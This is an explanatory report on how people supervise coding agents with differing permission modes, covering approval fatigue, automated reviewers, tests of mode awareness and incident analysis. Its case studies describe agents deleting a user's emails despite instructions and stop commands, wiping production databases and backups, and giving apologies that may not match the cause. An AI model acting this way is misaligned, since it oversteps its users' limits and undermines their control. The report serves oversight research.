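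In the automated review group, seven of the ten requests were overreach, compared with seven of 18 in the group that approved everything. Participants in the automated review group therefore had good reason to be more suspicious, but they approved slightly more. They had no way of knowing how much the reviewer had already filtered out, just as a supervisor may not know why C is suddenly asking her something.

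The experiment was one short session with invented consequences, so its results may not apply to experienced developers working on their own files. But it weakens the case for the shared minimum rule, under which every agent asks before doing anything irreversible. The rule stops agents from taking such actions without the programmer's approval, but she can still approve them by habit. If none of her tasks requires an action, "never" is safer. In the experiment, "never" would have blocked all the overreach involving private information without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

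She also shouldn't judge her settings by how much in control she feels. Participants in all three groups reported feeling very much in control, including the group that blocked the least.

### Agents that ask too little or too much

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for cases in which agents hadn't carried out a task as their users expected. They used a language model to sort 6,623 reported failures into 23 types. The agent took a consequential action without asking in 276 cases (4.2%) and asked when it should have gone ahead in 81 (1.2%).

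People are more likely to post about a deleted folder than an unnecessary question, so these figures don't show that agents ask too little three times as often as they ask too much. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found almost no correlation between how often a failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

The survey is more useful on how serious the failures seem. Participants rated needless questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5. They considered acting without asking both more serious and harder to notice. Similarly, wrongly expecting C to ask is usually a worse mistake for the programmer than failing to notice that A is waiting.

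Some of the 276 complaints may come from mode confusion. A user who believes an agent will ask before deleting will report a failure when it deletes without asking, even if its settings allowed the deletion. The posts generally don't show whether the agent violated its settings or the user misunderstood them.

People who had experienced a failure more often proposed changing their instructions or checking the work, while those who had only imagined one more often proposed changing permissions. Better instructions can help, but the harness requests approval only when a rule requires it.

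### A procedure for answering a request

The programmer can combine these findings into five steps. Nobody has tested them as a procedure.

1. **Identify the agent.** She should look at its name and current permissions, and consider why it needs to ask. If C normally works without her, she should find out what its reviewing model blocked.
2. **Read the action itself**, including the command and the files or accounts it would affect. The agent's summary may leave out a detail that matters, such as a pattern that matches more files than she expects.
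3. **Work out its reach and whether she can undo it.** One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. A backup makes a deletion reversible, but nothing recalls a sent message.
4. **Check what "yes" covers.** It may cover one action, a class of actions or a change of mode.
5. **If she refuses, say what she is ruling out.** Salerno and colleagues distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password. After a plain "no", the agent may look for another way to get the same result.

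The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because similar buttons can have very different effects:

| Her answer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Approving one edit by A | That edit |
| Allowing every command that starts with `python` | Almost anything a program can do, now and later |
| Choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode" | The command, and a new mode for the work that follows |
| Approving an action after C's classifier has paused | The action, and a return to auto mode |
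| Overriding a refusal by Codex's reviewer | One more attempt at exactly the same action, which the reviewer can refuse again |

The last row could surprise someone who is used to A, where her approval is enough for the action to go ahead. According to OpenAI, the Codex reviewer takes a user's override into account but still follows its own policy. She might approve an action, move on to another agent and only later discover that the action never happened.

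She can't go through all five steps for each of A's 40 requests an hour, because at a minute each they would take up two-thirds of her time. She could do the first two steps every time and the rest only when the request comes from an agent that rarely asks, when the action would be hard to undo, or when her approval could cover more than one action.

Otherwise, she should choose the answer that covers one action and decide later, away from the prompt, whether to allow the whole class. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from fatigue or a deadline. For the same reason, the programmer should not assume that her own past approvals show what she wants to allow permanently.

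The tool could also help with the first step by showing C's requests in a different place from A's and giving the reason for each request, such as "blocked three times by the reviewing model" or "your rule: ask before pushing". This would make it harder to answer C by reflex, but its effect on mistakes is unknown.

### What an automated reviewer changes

An automated reviewer removes most of the requests that cause fatigue. In Anthropic's test, according to Hyrax, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its block rate didn't fall during the session. Anthropic ran the test while making the case for its own product, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. On this evidence, a supervisor who approves requests all day is probably worse at stopping dangerous commands than the automated reviewer.

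The classifier still let 116 of the dangerous commands through. A supervisor wouldn't have received an approval request for any of them, so they would have looked the same to her as safe commands.

A reviewer also gives her another mode to understand. She needs to know which actions it checks, since actions inside the sandbox usually don't reach it, and which requests still come to her. In Codex, for example, OpenAI notes that the user still decides whether the agent can control a desktop app, even when the reviewer is on. If she believes the reviewer handles everything, she could leave such a request waiting for hours.

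*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a feature of the coding tool Cursor that has the same name as OpenAI's reviewer in Codex. The two may work differently, so a supervisor who uses both should find out separately what each one checks and what it does after a refusal.

A reviewer that blocks dangerous actions itself depends less on the user's attention than one that passes them to her for a decision. The reviewer in Yan's experiment identified all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved nearly half of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action first and involves the user only after repeated blocks.

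A reviewer may help the programmer most with A, whose 40 requests an hour are the main source of her fatigue. Few of those requests are harmful. If a reviewer handled the routine ones and she kept a rule that A must ask her before doing anything irreversible, she would have fewer prompts and more reason to read each one. A and C would also follow more similar rules. However, she could no longer assume that nothing had changed when A sent no requests, and she would have to unlearn that assumption after months of working with A.

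She can keep some oversight by checking a sample of the reviewer's approvals. OpenAI says Codex keeps transcripts of its reviews on the user's computer by default. If she reads ten approvals at the end of the day, starting with deletions, pushes and anything sent outside the project, she can judge whether the reviewer allows actions she would have refused.

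## Testing supervisors and finding the cause when something goes wrong

Reading ten of the reviewer's approvals a day would show the programmer how well the reviewer works, but not whether her own beliefs about her agents are true. A false belief feels like a true one, so she can't find it by thinking harder. She needs to test her beliefs while nothing is wrong and, after an accident, work out whether a false one contributed.

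### Three ways to measure mode awareness

The easiest method is to ask people to rate their own understanding. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% of 115 practitioners said they fully understood how their agents behaved. But almost half of the 18 practitioners interviewed earlier described partial understanding or none. The two groups were mostly different people, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in understanding. Ticking "full understanding" may also be easier than explaining what an agent does. People can report which parts of a system confuse them, but not mistakes they don't know they are making.

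Questions with right answers are better evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compares two established ways of asking them. SAGAT pauses the task and hides the displays, so people must answer from memory. SPAM leaves the task running and the displays visible, and also times the answers.

Pausing the work to question a supervisor shows what she believes at that moment, but it interrupts her. Hiding the displays during the pause penalises someone who sensibly looks things up, while leaving them visible lets her find an answer she would never have looked for unprompted. Either way, the question itself can remind her, as when three pilots in the 1993 simulator study remembered the autothrottle only after the instructor asked about it.

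The third method is to build an event into the task that will expose a false belief. Sarter and Woods chose a set of beliefs and designed the flight to test them. During one climb, for example, the instructor pulled on the control yoke, which overrode the active climb mode. The pilot then had to say whether the aircraft would still level off at the selected altitude. Before takeoff, the instructor set a pointer on the engine display to a different thrust from the one in the computer and asked which the autothrottle would use. An observer recorded the answers on a sheet that already listed the likely courses of events.

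Such events come closest to real work, but researchers can fit only a few into a session, and participants may grow suspicious after the first. The events also reveal only the false beliefs that the researchers thought to look for.

Behaviour is hard to interpret, too. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, give the example of a driver who texts while her car still needs supervision. She may believe that the car is driving itself, or she may know that she should be watching and decide to answer her spouse anyway. They distinguish four cases:

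| | She acts correctly | She acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief about the mode is true | Mode awareness | A deliberate risk, distraction or another mistake |
| Her belief about the mode is false | Luck, or a design that steered her to the right action | Mode error |

Researchers who look only at behaviour can't tell the two cases in a column apart. Slow reactions are also ambiguous, because they can come from tiredness or inattention, as van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) note in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, a Dutch study of mode confusion in cars. Eye tracking can show whether someone looked at a label, but not whether she understood it. Van der Ploeg and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough, and describe a combined approach that tests what drivers know and records where they look and how they drive. This approach takes longer and is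 harder to use with large groups.

### Separating dangerous errors from costly ones

A test for agent supervisors should cover more than the current mode. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. The questions below follow that division and use the programmer's agents and the permissions in her table.

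| Question | Correct answer | Error if she gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A has been quiet for five minutes. Is it working or waiting for you? | Waiting | Costly |
| If agent B tried to delete the test data folder now, would it ask you? | No | Dangerous |
| If agent B tried to delete this branch now, would it ask you? | Yes | Costly |
| If you say nothing for an hour, could agent C push to the main branch? | Yes | Dangerous |

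A branch is a separate line of work in version control. Its records are in the `.git` folder, which B can't change without asking, so B should ask before deleting a branch. Whoever writes the test should confirm answers like this by trial. The question about agent C uses "could" because C's reviewing model doesn't always make the same decision.

Dangerous errors and delaying errors need separate scores, because a total score can hide the difference. An error is dangerous when the supervisor expects an agent to ask before acting and it doesn't. It causes delay when the supervisor expects an agent to carry on but it stops, or waits for an agent that is itself waiting. If two supervisors each answer 16 of 20 questions correctly, one may have made four delaying errors and the other four dangerous ones.

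The dangerous error rate is the number of times the supervisor wrongly expects the agent to ask, divided by the number of questions in which the agent wouldn't ask. Half the questions should be ones in which it wouldn't ask. Otherwise, a supervisor who always answers "it would ask" could get a good mark without knowing anything about her agents.

"I don't know" should have its own column, because it is much less worrying than a confident mistake.

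The programmer could run a simple version on herself. Three times a day, at random moments, she could write down whether each agent is working and whether it would ask before its next deletion, then check her answers. After ten days she would have 90 answers about deletions. If nine were wrong, her true error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, or in a wider range if her mistakes came in runs. That range is too wide for her to judge whether a new display has helped, but she might see which agent she keeps getting wrong.

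### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested whether one person makes more mode errors when supervising agents with different autonomy defaults. The closest is Yan's comparison of three permission designs, but each participant used only one design and supervised only one assistant. Yan's method is still a useful model because every participant faced the same scripted actions and the researcher knew in advance which actions went too far.

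The missing experiment would give each participant four agents, with either uniform or mixed settings, and a display that either shows each agent's mode or doesn't. All four conditions would use the same agents and tasks.

The hardest part is to make the settings different without making some agents freer than others. If the mixed group had two agents that always ask and two that never do, comparing it with four agents that always ask would also compare few requests with many. The number of requests affects the supervisor's workload, which matters in its own right. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose in a task with unmanned vehicles.

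One solution is to use two sets of rules that are equally strict:

| Action | Rule set 1 | Rule set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Delete a file | Asks | Goes ahead |
| Install a package | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Push to a shared repository | Asks | Goes ahead |

In the uniform conditions, half the participants would have all four agents on set 1, and the other half would have all four on set 2. In the mixed conditions, every participant would have two agents on each set. If the script included each action equally often, all participants would receive the same number of requests, and both kinds of error would be possible in every condition.

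Both displays would show whether each agent is working, waiting or finished. The mode-showing display would also show what the agent may do without asking, next to the box where the participant types. Any difference in results between the displays would then come from that information.

Participants would first study their own agents' rules until they could answer every question about them, so that later mistakes would be unlikely to come from never having learned the rules. During the session, the researchers would pause the task several times, hide the display and ask questions like those above. If the display stayed visible, participants could read the answers from it, and the test would show only that the labels were legible.

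Scripted events would show whether participants use the labels when nobody prompts them. For example, the task might be to have an agent tidy a folder that contains one file the participant needs to keep. If the agent deletes without asking, a participant who knows this will name the file in her instruction. One who expects the agent to ask first may not. Afterwards, the researchers should ask what she expected, because a participant who didn't name the file may have known the rule but forgotten the file.

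Negative transfer should also cause people in the mixed conditions to make more errors just after dealing with an agent on the other rule set. A colleague's change to an agent's settings is also worth testing, but only at the very end, because it would turn a uniform group into a mixed one.

If mixed settings caused more errors with the plain display but not with the mode-showing one, supervisors could keep different settings and ask for displays that show the mode. If they caused more errors with both, the case for giving all agents the same rules would be stronger. If they caused no more errors with either display, that case would be weaker, but only for habits that can form within one session. The programmer's habits with A took a morning to form, and some people's will have taken months.

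### How many answers the experiment needs

Suppose dangerous errors make up 10% of the relevant answers in one condition and 5% in another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (5% significance). The number of answers needed in each condition is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 431

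The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The middle term measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference the researchers want to detect.

About 430 answers would be enough only if they were independent. Answers from the same person aren't, because someone who has misunderstood B will probably get several questions about B wrong. To allow for this, researchers multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of relevant answers per person and r is how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The table assumes that r is 0.1, which is a guess.

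| Relevant answers per person | Answers needed per condition | People needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 431 | 431 |
| 10 | 819 | 82 |
| 20 | 1,250 | 63 |
| 40 | 2,113 | 53 |

Asking each person more questions helps less and less. With r at 0.1, the study would need at least about 43 people per condition, however many questions each person answered. Only half the questions would test for dangerous errors, so getting 20 relevant answers from each person would take 40 questions.

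If each person gave 20 relevant answers, the four conditions would need about 250 people. Testing whether the better display reduces the harm from mixed settings would take about twice as many, because researchers would have to compare two differences. Yan's 113 participants were enough to detect a gap of 20 percentage points but would be too few here. Having each person try both uniform and mixed settings would require fewer people, but habits from the first session could carry over into the second, and that carryover is the effect under study.

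### Deciding whether a false belief caused an incident

A supervisor made a mode error if her action, or her silence, would have been right in the mode she believed was active, but the system was in a different mode. If she was right about the mode, the accident had another cause. If her response would have been wrong even in the mode she believed was active, she made some other mistake, whether or not she was also confused about the mode.

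Damage can follow a mode error without being caused by it. If B had asked before deleting the programmer's test data, the programmer might still have approved, just as Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. So an investigator also has to ask whether asking for approval would have changed the outcome.

Answering these questions takes several kinds of record:

| What the investigator needs to know | Records |
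|---|---|
| What the agent could do without asking | Software version, mode, rules, sandbox and account access, with the time of every change |
| What instructions the model was working from | The full text passed to the model, including any shortened version of the conversation |
| What the agent did | A timed log of actions, requests, approvals and refusals |
| What the supervisor could see | The display and alerts at the time, and when she last opened the agent's window |
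| What she believed | Her messages before the incident, and an interview before she reads the logs |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep most of the records in the first three rows. It sorts the causes of incidents into the agent's design, the circumstances the agent worked in, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. An investigator who suspects mode confusion has to add the supervisor's beliefs to that list. She should also request records quickly, before they are deleted. The paper reported in 2025 that Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days.

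The agent's own explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) advises checking what actually changed instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. An agent's apology calls for the same caution, because it may fit the user's complaint without accurately describing the cause.

The records also have to rule out other explanations:

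| Rival explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| She knew the mode and took the risk | An earlier message in which she describes the agent's permissions correctly |
| The agent broke a limit that she was right about | The limit was still in the text the model was working from |
| The harness had a fault | An action went through that the settings should have stopped |
| She and the agent understood the task differently | She would have objected to the result whether or not the agent had asked first |
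| An attacker redirected the agent | Hidden instructions in an email or web page that it had read |

Overwork is harder to classify. It may explain why the supervisor had a false belief about an agent's mode, in which case it is a cause of the mode confusion and not an alternative explanation for what went wrong.

### The Meta researcher's inbox

Summer Yue directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she used OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini in her home, to sort her email. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she told it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on, and over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her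 phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

She expected the agent to make suggestions first and delete emails only after she approved. This belief is unusually clear because she wrote it down as an instruction. She had some grounds for it because, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the same routine had worked for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, which she later said had made her overconfident.

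The agent's actual instructions are less certain. Yue says her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, a step called compaction, which removed her instruction. If so, the agent made an uncommanded mode change from suggesting to deleting, apparently without any notice. Leaving it alone would have been right in the mode she believed was active, so her silence before 6:00 was a mode error. Her later messages weren't mode errors, because by then she knew what the agent was doing. The agent's failure to stop was a separate problem.

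The agent may also have extended an existing job to this inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that it was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added this one. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files, but wrote, "Maybe I missed something." If the limit she had set was still in the text the model was working from, she was right that it applied and the agent disregarded it. The agent's apology for violating her instructions doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it came after she had complained.

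She may also have been wrong from the start about how firm the limit was. It was a sentence in a conversation, and the published accounts mention no permission setting that would have blocked a deletion. If there was none, the agent's effective permissions included deleting her email all along. She couldn't have learned this from the toy inbox, because the agent followed the instruction there.

Based on her account, mode confusion is the most likely explanation, but only the text passed to the model after compaction could confirm it. Public records differ on the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says it attempted to delete emails. Neither entry gives the agent's permission settings.

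### Two deleted databases

In the Replit deletion of July 2025, the agent acted during a freeze even though the founder using it had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against other requests, and that the prohibition doesn't physically stop it. If the founder knew this and relied on the agent to obey, he was right about its mode and the agent broke the limit. If he thought the freeze physically blocked changes, he was also wrong about what the agent could do, and leaving it connected to the live database was a mode error. Wang and colleagues don't say which he believed.

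In the second case, from 2026, a Cursor coding agent at the company PocketOS was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It used an access token issued for managing web domains. The token also allowed its user to delete production data, though nothing made this obvious, and the agent deleted the production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds.

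If the supervisor believed that the agent could affect only the staging copy, it was reasonable to let it work unattended, and the supervisor's mistake was about the agent's effective permissions. A label with the mode's name would not have corrected that mistake, because the token gave the agent the extra power. But Wang and colleagues don't report what the supervisor believed, or whether anyone knew that the agent could use the token. The agent later said that it had "violated every principle" it was given, which suggests that it may have broken instructions as well.

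### What 695 incident records contain and omit

Both database cases come from the collection that Wang and colleagues used to classify failures between people and agents. They started with 3,754 records from two public sources, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. Searches by product name, tag and title produced 979 candidates. After removing 29 duplicates and 255 cases that didn't fit their definition, they had 695 left.

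They also checked a random sample of 280 records that their searches had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, all of which fitted the existing categories. At that rate, the searches missed roughly 230 incidents.

Two researchers developed the categories from 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure types and 0.95 for autonomy. One incident could count under several failure types. "Low autonomy" meant the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and "high autonomy" meant the agent took the lead.

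| Failure type | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role: people don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance: they can't tell where information came from | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility: they can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control: they can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
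| Boundary violation: it goes beyond what the user understood she had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention: people see the problem too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure: an attempt to stop it or take over doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority: old permissions spread to new activities | 16 | 28 |
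| Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 |

All 12 types of failure occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form a failure takes but doesn't remove the type of failure. This is less surprising given that the categories are broad and were shaped mostly by low-autonomy cases, which made up 453 of the 695 incidents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that the counts describe what people reported publicly, not how often each failure happens.

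Mode confusion isn't one of the 12 types, and the counts can't be used to estimate it. The researchers categorized cases by observable evidence and avoided inferring what people were thinking. They also merged cases in which users couldn't tell what an agent could access with cases in which an agent did more than the user had asked. Both count as boundary violations, although the first kind may involve a false belief and the second may not. Yue's case is given as an example of a failed intervention, a label that describes the minutes after 6:00 but not the belief that led up to them.

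According to Wang and colleagues, neither source records the agent's autonomy level, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was an approval checkpoint, whether the outcome could be undone, or who was harmed. Identifying mode confusion would also require recording the agent's effective permissions, what the display showed, and what the supervisor expected.

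The programmer can keep such a record herself in a few lines. For the deleted folder, she might write: "10:41, B deleted 12 files. I expected it to ask first. It was in 'Ask for approval' mode, settings unchanged. I last looked at 10:15. Restored from backup." She should also record surprises that cause no harm. Most mode errors are harmless, so they rarely reach a public database, and a week later she may have forgotten what she expected.
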